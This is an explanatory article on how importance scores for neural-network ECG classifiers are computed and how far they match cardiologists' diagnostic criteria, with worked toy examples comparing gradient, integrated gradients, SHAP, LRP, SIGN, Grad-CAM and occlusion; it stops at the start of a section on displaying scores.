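# Importance scores in ECG classifiers and whether they match clinical diagnostic features

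## What does a clinician read in an ECG, and what would count as a match?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and quick, and doctors use it to look for heart attacks, rhythm disturbances, enlarged chambers and problems with electrical conduction in the heart. Researchers have been developing computer programs to read ECGs since the early 1960s. The older programs mostly measured the same intervals and wave heights a doctor would and applied written rules to them. Many newer ones are neural networks, which learn to interpret the raw trace from labelled examples, without anyone writing down the rules they learn.

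To get some idea of that rule, researchers compute an *importance score* for each moment in each channel of the recording. This number is meant to express how much the signal there mattered to the network's output. Papers also call it attribution, relevance or saliency. All the scores for one ECG make up an *importance map*, usually drawn as colour over the trace. A cardiologist who sees the ST segment highlighted on an ECG that a network has labelled as a heart attack will probably find the map convincing. Whether that is justified depends on what clinicians look for in such an ECG and on what the network used, which may be something else.

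### The heartbeat on the trace

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs to produce twelve voltage signals called leads. Each lead records the same heartbeat from a different direction. Leads II, III and aVF face the lower (inferior) wall of the heart. Leads I, aVL, V5 and V6 face its left side. Leads V1 to V4 run across the front of the chest, over the heart's front wall and the partition between the ventricles, its two main pumping chambers. Lead aVR records the heart from the right shoulder, so most of the beat appears upside down. Clinicians call leads that face adjoining regions "contiguous". *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Thygesen, 2018) groups them as I with aVL, V1 through V6, and II with III and aVF.

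A normal beat starts in the right atrium, one of the heart's two small upper chambers. *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, by Mehari, Sundar and colleagues, describes what follows. The impulse spreads through both atria and produces the P wave, a low bump. It pauses at the atrioventricular node, the junction between atria and ventricles, and the trace runs nearly flat. The impulse then travels quickly down two bundles of conducting fibres and activates the ventricles, which produces the tall, narrow QRS complex. Q is an initial downward deflection, R is the upward spike, and S is the dip after it. The T wave comes last, as the ventricles recharge.

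The ST segment lies between the QRS complex and the T wave and is normally close to the baseline. The J point is where the QRS complex ends and the ST segment begins. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, give measurements for 8,939 people in a Danish population study, which show what sizes to expect:

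| Measurement | Median | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 158 ms | 126 to 204 ms |
| QRS duration | 92 ms | 76 to 118 ms |
| QT interval | 408 ms | 364 to 460 ms |
| R peak, lead V5 | 1.38 mV | 0.70 to 2.43 mV |
| T peak, lead V5 | 0.35 mV | 0.12 to 0.70 mV |
| J point, lead V5 | −0.005 mV | −0.054 to 0.048 mV |

A normal P wave lasts less than 120 ms and rises less than 0.25 mV. The R peak is about four times as tall as the T wave, and the J point is close to zero. In most leads, a rise of 1 mm on ECG paper (0.1 mV) at the J point is enough to suggest a heart attack, although it is about a fourteenth of the median R peak's height.

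### Criteria for the main diagnoses

Myocardial infarction (a heart attack) is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood, and ischaemia is the shortage of blood that leads to it. The current ECG thresholds for both come from the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026), a consensus statement of the European, American and world heart associations. The atrial thresholds in the lower rows are the conventional ones.

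| Finding | Leads | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acute: ST elevation at the J point | Two contiguous leads | 1 mm or more; in V2 and V3, 2.5 mm for men under 40, 2 mm for older men, 1.5 mm for women |
| Acute: ST depression at the J point | Two contiguous leads | 0.5 mm or more, with the segment horizontal or sloping down |
| Acute: T-wave inversion | Two contiguous leads | 1 mm or more |
| Prior infarction: Q wave | Two contiguous leads | At least 40 ms long, or at least a quarter of the R wave in depth, or both |
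| Left atrial enlargement: P wave | II for length, V1 for the terminal part | 120 ms or longer; terminal part more than 0.1 mV below baseline for more than 40 ms |
| Right atrial enlargement: P wave | II, III, aVF | Taller than 2.5 mm |

The acute changes must be new or at least changing. The thresholds for ST elevation also apply only if the patient has neither a thickened left ventricle nor a block in one of the conducting bundles, since either one shifts the ST segment by itself.

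ST deviation is the difference in height between two points on the trace. Thygesen measures the J point against the onset of the QRS complex, about 90 ms earlier in a typical beat. Without that baseline, a reader could not tell whether the J point was raised. An importance map for a network that measured ST elevation exactly as a cardiologist does might therefore reasonably highlight some of the trace before the QRS complex as well as after it.

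An acute infarction can also show outside the ST segment. Mills and colleagues list several other patterns of a blocked artery, including broad, symmetrical T waves out of proportion to the preceding QRS complex. An infarction at the back of the heart may appear in V1 to V3 as ST *depression*. Up to one in four patients treated for an infarction without ST elevation turn out to have a completely blocked artery. ST elevation also has other causes, including harmless ones and inflammation of the sac around the heart. Such inflammation tends to raise the segment across many leads, whereas a blocked artery usually raises it in one region and often depresses it in the opposite leads. The diagnosis also needs evidence from outside the ECG, a rise or fall in the blood level of troponin, which is a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The ST segment is therefore a reasonable first place to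 expect colour on an importance map, but a map that highlighted a T wave would not be wrong for that reason alone.

The reference criteria for old infarctions have changed. In 2018, Thygesen accepted a Q wave at least 30 ms long and 1 mm deep in most leads, or any Q wave longer than 20 ms in V2 and V3. In 2026, Mills and colleagues returned to the older, stricter rule in the table because it agrees better with full-thickness scars on magnetic resonance imaging. A shallow 32 ms Q wave next to a tall R wave could therefore count as a sign of prior infarction under the 2018 criteria but not the 2026 ones.

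The atrial criteria follow from the order in which the atria fire. The right atrium fires first, so its enlargement tends to make the P wave taller. The left fires last, so its enlargement lengthens the wave and deepens its final part in V1. Researchers often multiply the depth of that final part by its duration to get a "terminal force", but they disagree on the cutoff for an abnormal value. *High prevalence of atrial conduction abnormalities in Lewy body disease* (2025) uses 4,000 µV·ms, following an international consensus paper, while *Atrial cardiomyopathy* (2025) uses 5,000. More importantly, the P wave is an imperfect guide to atrial size. According to *Electrocardiogram and left atrial abnormality*, the left atrial criteria have a specificity of 85 to 90% but low sensitivity, so they rarely flag normal atria but miss many enlarged ones. Slow conduction between the atria produces the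 same changes in an atrium of normal size.

"Non-specific ST-T changes" is a residual label for an ST segment slightly off the baseline, or a T wave that is flat or shallowly inverted, when the size, shape or distribution doesn't point to a particular cause. The label has no threshold of its own, and it doesn't mean the changes are harmless. Thygesen warns that shifts smaller than the official limits can still come from acute ischaemia.

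Two conduction faults appear often in research on importance maps because their criteria are relatively precise. In atrioventricular (AV) block, the impulse passes from the atria to the ventricles late or not at all, and the mildest form shows only as a PR interval longer than 200 ms. In bundle branch block, one of the two conducting bundles fails, so one ventricle activates late and the QRS complex widens beyond 120 ms. The shape of the QRS complex in V1 and the left-sided leads distinguishes right from left bundle branch block.

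### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

An ECG classifier takes a grid of voltages, with twelve leads sampled over time, and outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, for each diagnosis it covers. A ten-second recording at 500 samples per second has 60,000 voltages across the twelve leads, and a full importance map gives each one a score. Some networks instead take a *median beat*, which is one representative heartbeat per lead, made by aligning the beats in a recording and taking their median.

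Much of the research uses PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second 12-lead ECGs from 18,869 patients. Each recording has one or more of 71 labels, which include infarctions by location, atrial enlargement and non-specific ST changes. The recordings are available at 500 and 100 samples per second, and the lower rate is popular because training on it takes less computation. However, it preserves less detail in the waveform. At 100 samples per second, a 40 ms Q wave spans only four samples and the J point at most one.

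Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained four networks on PTB-XL, one each for AV block, ischaemia, and right and left bundle branch block. As is usual with such classifiers, each label applies to the whole recording. The label "infarction", for example, doesn't indicate that the diagnosis rests on the ST segment in V2 to V4, so the network can learn any regularity that separates the labelled ECGs from the rest.

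Networks can find regularities where no clinician would look. Hicks and colleagues trained one to estimate heart rate from a single median beat. A person works out heart rate from the distance between beats, which a single beat doesn't show. In a second group of people, the network's estimates were still off by only 1.6 beats per minute on average, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the mean.

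### Four senses of "match"

Suppose a network labels an ECG as left atrial enlargement, and the importance map highlights the P wave. Saying that the map matches the clinical criteria could mean at least four things.

In the weakest kind of match, the map colours the part of the beat where a clinician would look, such as the P wave. To check this over thousands of beats, Gumpfer and colleagues drew reference masks, which mark the stretch of the heartbeat that is diagnostic for each condition under clinical guidelines. The masks specify only time, so they are the same for every lead.

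A match could also require the importance to fall in the right lead. The criteria for the left atrium concern the P wave in II and V1, so highlighting the P wave in V4 does not clearly match them. The lead matters more in infarction, because the spread of ST elevation across the leads helps to distinguish a blocked artery from an inflamed heart sac. Some maps cannot show which leads were important, such as those of Hicks and colleagues, who averaged importance over the twelve leads before drawing them.

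An importance score also doesn't show which property of a wave mattered. A P wave can be too long, too tall or too deep at its end, and highlighting on it could mean any of these, since the score isn't in millivolts or milliseconds. On the ST segment, highlighting could mean the height of the J point, the slope after it or the curve of the whole segment. Durations are especially difficult, because a duration is the distance between two edges and it isn't clear where on the trace "too long" should appear. Hicks and colleagues made importance maps for networks trained to measure intervals. For the QT interval, the maps highlighted the two ends, which are the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. For QRS duration, they highlighted the complex itself. Either seems a reasonable way to mark a length, but comparing them with a mask of the whole interval would give very different scores.

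The strictest kind of match requires the network's output to depend on the highlighted region, so that changing the region would change the output. A map can highlight the correct part of the beat in the correct lead even when the output depends on other parts of the recording.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Plausibility* is agreement between an importance map and the region clinicians would inspect, while *faithfulness* is agreement between the map and what the model's output depends on. Checking whether the map highlights the right part of the beat and the right lead tests plausibility, and it can be done with a textbook and no access to the network. Whether the network actually uses the highlighted signal is a question of faithfulness, which only experiments on the network can settle. Checking whether the network responds to the same property of the signal as the clinical rule involves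 both, because one has to find out what the network responds to and then compare that with the rule.

The features that algorithms rank as important can differ from those clinicians use, as in left bundle branch block, which clinicians diagnose from the width and shape of the QRS complex. Mehari and colleagues took 117 standard ECG measurements from PTB-XL recordings and had a range of algorithms rank them by how well they separate patients from healthy people. The shape of the T wave repeatedly ranked as important, although clinicians do not use it for this diagnosis. Its correlation with QRS duration helps explain the result. In these data, the correlation was −0.82 for the T-wave shape in lead I, so either measurement carries much of the information in the other.

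If a network has learned to detect left bundle branch block from the T wave alone, a map that highlights the QRS complex would be plausible but unfaithful. A cardiologist would approve of it and come away with a false belief about the network. A map that highlights the T wave would be faithful but implausible, and the cardiologist might well reject it even though it describes the network more accurately.

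Gumpfer and colleagues applied two variants of one explanation method to the same ischaemia classifier. One variant placed 4.6% of the positive importance on the ST segment, and the other placed 63.8% there. Because the classifier was the same, the difference comes from the method. The map with 63.8% is far more plausible, but it isn't necessarily more faithful to the classifier, and Gumpfer and colleagues state explicitly that they measured only plausibility. If the classifier had learned to ignore the ST segment, the map with 4.6% would be more faithful.

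Finding out what a network depends on requires changing its input. Hicks and colleagues mapped importance scores for a network that measures the PR interval, and the map highlighted the T wave, which lies outside that interval. They suggested that the network may need to process the whole beat before it can isolate the part it measures. They also blanked out one wave at a time and measured the error again. The average error rose from 2.7 to 3.8 ms without the T wave and to 33 ms without the P wave.

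## How is an importance score computed for an ECG?

An ECG classifier receives a table of voltages, x, with a row for each moment and a column for each lead. The voltage in one cell is xᵢ. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 2.5-second extracts at 100 samples per second, so each table had 250 rows, 12 columns and 3,000 voltages. The classifier's score for one diagnosis is S(x). An explanation method uses S and x to compute an importance score, sᵢ, for each cell.

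S is usually the raw class score, before the last step of the network converts it into a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score because in their photograph classifier the probability of one class could rise just because the scores of the others fell. ECG networks often compute a separate probability p for each diagnosis, which avoids that problem. But the slope of p is the slope of S multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a map of the probability would be faintest for the ECGs with the most confident predictions. The example code on the PyPI page *SIGNed explanations*, which describes a software package for importance maps, removes the conversion step before it computes any scores.

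A toy classifier with three inputs is enough to show how the methods differ. It takes the R peak, one sample from the ST segment and the T peak, all from one lead and in millivolts:

S = 0.5 × R + 4 × ST + 1 × T

Suppose a patient has R = 1.5, ST = 0.1 and T = 0.3. Then S = 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.45. The ST sample has by far the largest weight, as one would want in a heart attack detector, but the R peak adds the most to the total because it is fifteen times as tall as the ST sample.

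### Plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient is the slope of the class score with respect to each voltage:

sᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

The slope for a voltage sample measures how fast S would change if that voltage rose slightly and everything else stayed the same. Software finds all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as in training. In the toy classifier, the slopes are the weights, which are 0.5 for R, 4 for ST and 1 for T, so the ST sample ranks first.

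Simonyan and colleagues started from this linear case, where the size of a weight naturally measures importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given input it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the slopes of the score at that input. They took the absolute values of these slopes, so the brightest pixels were those where a small change would move the score most. ECG papers often call the result a saliency map.

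Slopes in a deep network can jump between nearly identical inputs, which makes the map speckled. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces this by adding random noise to the ECG many times, computing the gradient for each noisy copy and averaging:

sᵢ = average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies of x

The *Explanation Methods List* for SignXAI, another explanation package, gives defaults of 50 copies and a noise scale of 0.2. If that scale were in millivolts, the noise would be twice as large as a 0.1 mV ST elevation, and the average would mostly reflect ECGs whose ST segments differ from the patient's. A related method, VarGrad, takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, so its scores are highest where the slope varies most between copies. None of this changes the toy result, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

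### Gradient × input

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed multiplying each slope by the value of the input itself:

sᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

This gives scores of 0.75 for R, 0.4 for ST and 0.3 for T in the toy classifier. The R peak now ranks first, although the classifier and the ECG are the same.

The two rankings disagree because they measure different things. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) separates methods of *sensitivity*, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, from methods of *attribution*, such as gradient × input. Sensitivity is how much a small change in a voltage changes the output, while attribution is the share of the present output that the voltage accounts for. In the toy classifier, a rise of 0.1 mV adds 0.4 to S at the ST sample but only 0.05 at the R peak. The R peak's score of 0.75 is still correct as an attribution, because more than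 half of the 1.45 comes from that peak.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that gradient × input is a linear estimate of what each voltage contributes relative to an input of zero. The R peak gets 0.75 because the method compares the patient's recording with one that has no R wave. Few cardiologists would think to make that comparison, since almost everyone has an R wave.

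### Integrated gradients

The slope at the patient's own ECG can also be a poor measure of what a voltage contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example that can be adapted to the ST segment. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as ST elevation goes from 0 to 1 mm, then stays at 1, the slope is zero for a patient with 2 mm of elevation. Both the plain gradient and gradient × input then give the ST segment a score of zero, even though the output depends on nothing else.

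Integrated gradients, the method they proposed, avoids this by collecting slopes all the way from a reference signal x′ to the real ECG:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

In practice, one chooses a reference signal, creates intermediate signals evenly spaced between it and the ECG, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the ECG and the reference. SignXAI uses 50 steps by default, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. In the 2 mm example, the slope is 1 per millimetre over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 per millimetre, and multiplying it by 2 mm gives the ST segment a score of 1, equal to the entire output.

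When the reference is a flat line at zero, the intermediate signals are copies of the ECG at reduced height. Halfway along the path, a 1 mm ST elevation is only 0.5 mm, below the usual clinical threshold. The method therefore includes slopes from ECGs that the network might well classify as normal, so it can pick up a change that the slope at the end of the path misses.

The scores obey a sum rule, usually called completeness:

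sum of all sᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

The toy classifier gives S = 0 for a flat line, so the integrated gradients scores must add up to 1.45. They are 0.75, 0.4 and 0.3, the same as for gradient × input, because the gradient is constant along the path. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes gradient × input as integrated gradients with a single step. The two methods give different scores only where the network is nonlinear.

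Completeness puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 0.4 represents a change of 0.4 in the output. It also provides a check on the arithmetic. If the scores don't add up to the total change, the calculation needs more steps. But completeness doesn't guarantee that the change is divided correctly among the inputs, since a method that assigned the entire 1.45 to the first sample of lead I would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further requirements, including that an input with no effect on the function should get zero and that two networks that compute the same function should get the same map. Together with a condition on symmetrical inputs, these single out the straight-line path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so they don't make integrated gradients free of assumptions.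 The proofs also don't determine which reference to use.

### Choosing the reference signal

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral reference for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for a photograph classifier. The obvious equivalent for an ECG is a flat line at 0 mV, and SignXAI uses zeros by default. But there are good reasons to doubt that a flat line is neutral.

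A flat line on a monitor means a stopped heart or a loose electrode. A network trained on beating hearts probably had no flat lines in its training data, and nothing in its training forces its output for one to be near zero. Anyone using a flat line as the reference should at least compute S(x′). If the network gives the flat line a high score for infarction, the importance scores will explain how the ECG's score differs from that high score, which is not the comparison the user wanted.

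A zero reference also hides findings in which a wave is missing. Every score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a sample that lies exactly on the zero line scores zero, however much the network depends on it. Suppose a classifier detects flat T waves, a form of non-specific ST-T change, by giving the T sample a weight of −1, and a patient's T wave is completely flat. The T sample scores −1 × (0 − 0) = 0 against a zero reference, but −1 × (0 − 0.35) = +0.35 against a reference beat with an ordinary T wave of 0.35 mV.

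The voltage that counts as zero depends on how the recording was preprocessed. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, rescaled every recording to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which is common practice. This makes zero the recording's average voltage rather than the quiet baseline between beats. We can shift zero in the toy example by raising all three voltages by 0.2 mV and subtracting 1.1 from the classifier's score to keep its output at 1.45. Gradient × input then gives 0.85 for R, 1.2 for ST and 0.5 for T, so the ST sample moves from second place to first even though the output is unchanged.

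*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes that such a shift does not change the plain gradient. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022), integrated gradients scores also stay the same under a change of scale or offset if the reference changes along with the input and the model is adjusted to match. With a flat line at 0.2 mV as the new reference, the toy scores go back to 0.75, 0.4 and 0.3.

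A normal heartbeat may be the better reference. Take one with R = 1.4, ST = 0 and T = 0.35, which is close to the medians that Hicks and colleagues found in lead V5. Its toy score is 1.05, so the importance scores have to add up to 0.4:

| Input | Patient minus reference | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R peak | 0.10 mV | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ST sample | 0.10 mV | 4 | 0.40 |
| T peak | −0.05 mV | 1 | −0.05 |

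The ST sample now gets most of the importance, and the R peak gets almost none because it is about as tall as a normal one. These scores come much closer to answering a cardiologist's question of how the trace differs from what it should look like.

The normal heartbeat used as the reference has to line up with the patient's beats, because the method subtracts it from the patient's ECG sample by sample. If they don't line up, the intermediate signals contain two sets of QRS complexes, one fading out and the other fading in, and the scores will partly reflect the mismatch in timing. Median beats make alignment easier, though a reference with a different PR or QT interval would still be misaligned in places. Users of the method also have to decide whose normal heartbeat to use.

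### SHAP and its approximations

Using many references makes the choice less arbitrary. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, used 150 normal ECGs as the comparison group for a network that separates normal from abnormal recordings. They cut each recording to a 400 ms window around the QRS complex and T wave. Their method, GradientSHAP, repeatedly draws a reference from the group and a random point on the line between it and the patient's ECG, and averages:

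sᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ over random references and random points on the path

The scores should then add up to the classifier's output for the patient minus its *mean* output over the references, a rule that *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives. For a linear classifier, the scores in effect compare each voltage with its average across the references.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is named after the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. One starts from the reference, switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and records how much S changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is the average change in S when that input is switched, taken over every possible order of switching. Three inputs can be switched in six orders, but 3,000 voltages have so many possible orders that all practical versions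 of SHAP are approximations.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. The clinical rule for ST elevation, which requires elevation in two contiguous leads, provides an example. If a classifier's score is the smaller of the elevations in V3 and V4, a patient with 1 mm in V3 and 3 mm in V4 scores 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give V3 the full 1 and V4 nothing, because V3 limits the score along the whole path. Shapley values give each lead 0.5, because the score changes only when the second lead is switched from zero to its measured value, and each lead is second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function with abstract inputs, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The difference is considerable for someone reading the map, because integrated gradients leave V4, the lead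 with the most obvious elevation, uncoloured.

DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values using DeepLIFT, a method described below. KernelSHAP doesn't need gradients. It switches random subsets of the inputs between patient and reference values, records the output each time and fits a weighted linear regression. LIME is similar but fits its linear model to randomly altered versions of the ECG being explained. Both need many runs of the network to separate the effects of thousands of inputs. Dobiczek and colleagues used 100 evaluations per ECG for KernelSHAP and 500 for LIME. Even at 100 samples per second, a 400 ms window of twelve leads has 480 voltages, so 100 evaluations cannot determine a separate importance value for each one. Grouping neighbouring samples into segments would help, but the map would be coarser.

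### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Another family of methods divides the classifier's output among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the ECG's voltages.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs both the ECG and a reference through the network and records how each neuron's input and output differ between the two runs. At each neuron it then uses the ratio of these differences in place of the slope:

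mᵢ = change in output ÷ change in input, multiplied together through the layers

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × mᵢ

For the patient with 2 mm of ST elevation, where the model's output levels off at 1 mm, the ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients gives the same score but takes far more computation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, passes down shares of the output itself. Suppose neuron j in one layer already has a relevance Rⱼ. It receives a contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ from each neuron i below it, where w is the weight of the connection, and zⱼ is the total of these contributions plus a constant. Neuron i then gets

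Rᵢ = sum over j of xᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) × Rⱼ

At the input layer, xᵢ is the voltage of sample i and Rᵢ is its importance score. When ε = 0, the rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The toy classifier has one layer, and the ST sample contributed 0.4 of the 1.45 total, so its importance score is 0.4.

The constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero, but it also absorbs some relevance. With ε = 0.05, the toy scores become 0.725, 0.387 and 0.29, which add up to about 1.40. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), relevance is lost at neurons whose incoming contributions are weak or contradict each other. The size of ε therefore affects the scores. Gumpfer and colleagues set it to half the standard deviation of the input.

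LRP can give the same scores as gradient × input, although the two methods look very different. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) cites a proof that their results are identical when ε is zero and every neuron is a ReLU, a common type that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. With a larger ε, the results may differ. Wave height also affects LRP scores, because the LRP formula includes the factor xᵢ.

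Another version, the αβ rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores the negative ones. If the toy patient had ST *depression* of 0.1 mV, the contributions would be 0.75 from R, −0.4 from ST and 0.3 from T, for an output of 0.65. The rule would divide the 0.65 between R (0.46) and T (0.19), and the ST sample would score 0.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that DeepLIFT and LRP can each produce different maps for two networks that are wired differently but give the same output for every possible ECG. At least part of the map then reflects the wiring, which has no clinical meaning.

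### The SIGN variants

If multiplying by the voltage favours tall waves, one remedy is to keep only the voltage's sign:

sᵢ = sign(xᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The sign is +1 for a positive voltage and −1 for a negative one. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, published this formula for small photographs as "Gradient * Sign-of-Input". They reasoned that an input supports a class when its value and its gradient have the same sign, and that the size of the score should come from the gradient alone. Nils Gumpfer and colleagues introduced SIGN in 2023, also to remove a bias from explanations of images. The PyPI page for their software, *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, gives the full name as "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations". The package uses a threshold μ, normally zero, to decide which values count as positive.

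SIGN can also modify LRP, but it changes only the rule for the input layer, where the raw voltage would otherwise be a multiplying factor. The layers above still use activations computed from the real voltages, so wave height can still affect the result indirectly.

For the toy patient, gradient × SIGN gives 0.5 for R, 4 for ST and 1 for T, which puts the ST sample first again. With ST elevation, these are the same numbers as the plain gradient. The difference appears when the ST segment is depressed:

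| Method | R, 1.5 mV | ST, +0.1 mV | ST, −0.1 mV | T, 0.3 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.5 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

The plain gradient is 4 in both cases, because raising the ST sample would raise the output whether the segment starts above or below the baseline. The SIGN score is negative for the depressed segment, which is correct because this classifier detects elevation and a depressed segment lowers its output. If the weight were −4 instead, the classifier would detect depression. The plain gradient for the depressed segment would then be −4, and a map that displays only positive scores would leave the segment blank. The SIGN score would be (−1) × (−4) = +4, so the map would show the segment as evidence for the diagnosis.

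SIGN also has drawbacks. Its scores add up to 5.5 for an output of 1.45, so they are no longer shares of the output. They also jump at the baseline. An ST sample at +0.01 mV scores 4 and one at −0.01 mV scores −4, whereas gradient × input would move only from 0.04 to −0.04. The J point normally lies close to zero, so a little noise could flip the sign of its score in many people. SIGN seems to be a correction if the aim is to find what the network is sensitive to, but it discards information that gradient × input keeps about what contributed to the output. Gumpfer and colleagues have measured how strongly the various methods follow wave height on real ECGs.

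### Grad-CAM in one dimension

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced for photographs in 2017, doesn't compute a score for each voltage. It uses the last convolutional layer of the network. Such a layer has a set of channels, each of which is a curve over time that rises where the recording contains some pattern the network has learned. Write Aₖ(t) for the value of channel k at position t. Grad-CAM first finds how strongly the class score depends on each channel overall, then adds up the channels with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

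aₖ = average over t of ∂S/∂Aₖ(t)

M(t) = the larger of 0 and the sum over k of aₖ × Aₖ(t)

For example, if two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, the map is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 at a position where the channel values are 2 and 3. Where the values are 1 and 4, the sum is negative (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3), so the map is 0. Software then stretches M(t) to the length of the recording. MathWorks' *Investigate ECG Signal Classifications Using GradCAM*, a tutorial on detecting an irregular heart rhythm, uses the result to colour each moment of a single ECG trace.

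The Grad-CAM formula has no index for the lead. A one-dimensional network usually combines all twelve leads in its first layer, after which its channels vary only over time. The map is therefore a single curve. Software can display this curve over every lead, but the curve can't show whether V2 or aVF mattered. It is also coarser than the signal, because the last layer has fewer positions than the recording has samples. Wagner and colleagues nevertheless found that Grad-CAM was the most popular method in ECG research. Its scores aren't directly multiplied by the voltage, but a channel that responds to steep, tall waves will still have large values at the QRS complex.

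### Occlusion

The most direct method is to cover part of the input and watch what happens to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with patches of photographs. For an ECG, one replaces a short window W in one or more leads, runs the network again and takes the difference:

s(W) = S(x) − S(x with W replaced)

One then slides the window along the ECG and repeats the process. The method needs no gradients and works on any classifier. In the toy example, replacing each input with zero lowers the score by 0.75, 0.4 and 0.3, the same values as gradient × input.

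When part of an ECG is blanked out to measure its importance, the choice of replacement values matters as much as the choice of reference signal does for integrated gradients. Suh and colleagues, who blanked out stretches of ECG to test importance maps, filled each 64 ms window with its own mean to erase detail while keeping the general shape. This works well for a spiky QRS complex. But if an ST segment is raised and level, the mean equals the original voltage, so the fill changes nothing and the importance score is zero. Filling with zeros removes the elevation but can leave an unphysiological step at each end of the window. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a network's output score may fall because such an input is unlike its training data, rather than because the removed segment mattered. The same problem complicates experiments that test whether a highlighted region drives the output.

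Occlusion scores don't have to add up to the output either. In the example with V3 and V4, where the classifier outputs the smaller of the two elevations, removing either lead lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each lead therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output.

### What absolute values remove

Many studies take the absolute values of the scores before displaying or analysing a map. For the plain gradient, this removes the information about whether a higher or lower voltage would raise the classifier's output. A slope of 4 on the ST sample means that the output rises with ST elevation, and a slope of −4 means that it rises with ST depression, but both become 4 when the sign is dropped.

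With gradient × input, integrated gradients and SIGN, a negative score is evidence against the diagnosis. The toy patient with ST elevation has scores of 0.75, 0.4 and 0.3, and the one with ST depression has 0.75, −0.4 and 0.3. Taking absolute values makes the two maps identical, even though the classifier's output is 1.45 for the first patient and 0.65 for the second. It also breaks the sum rule, because the second patient's scores then add up to 1.45 instead of 0.65.

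Keeping only positive scores ensures that every score shown still means evidence for the diagnosis, but it removes the depressed ST segment from the toy map. *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents its ECG model's integrated gradients this way. That may be desirable for a classifier of ST elevation, but the reader can no longer tell whether a missing segment counted against the diagnosis or had no effect.

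Researchers often decide which version of the scores to use by testing several. Suh and colleagues tested how well raw and absolute scores located premature beats and reported whichever version did better. Absolute scores did better for all seven methods that work backwards through the network. Dobiczek and colleagues compared positive, absolute and rescaled scores against cardiologists' markings. Their network had separate outputs for "normal" and "abnormal", so they first subtracted the "normal" scores from the "abnormal" scores and halved the result, so that a positive number meant evidence of abnormality. For healthy patients, they then reversed the sign to compare evidence of normality with the cardiologists' markings.

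## How are scores displayed and summarised across twelve leads?

A full importance map has too many scores to read as numbers, so software displays them as colours. To describe many patients, researchers average the scores over beats, parts of the beat or leads. Different choices at each of these steps can turn identical scores into pictures that a cardiologist would read quite differently.

### From scores to colour

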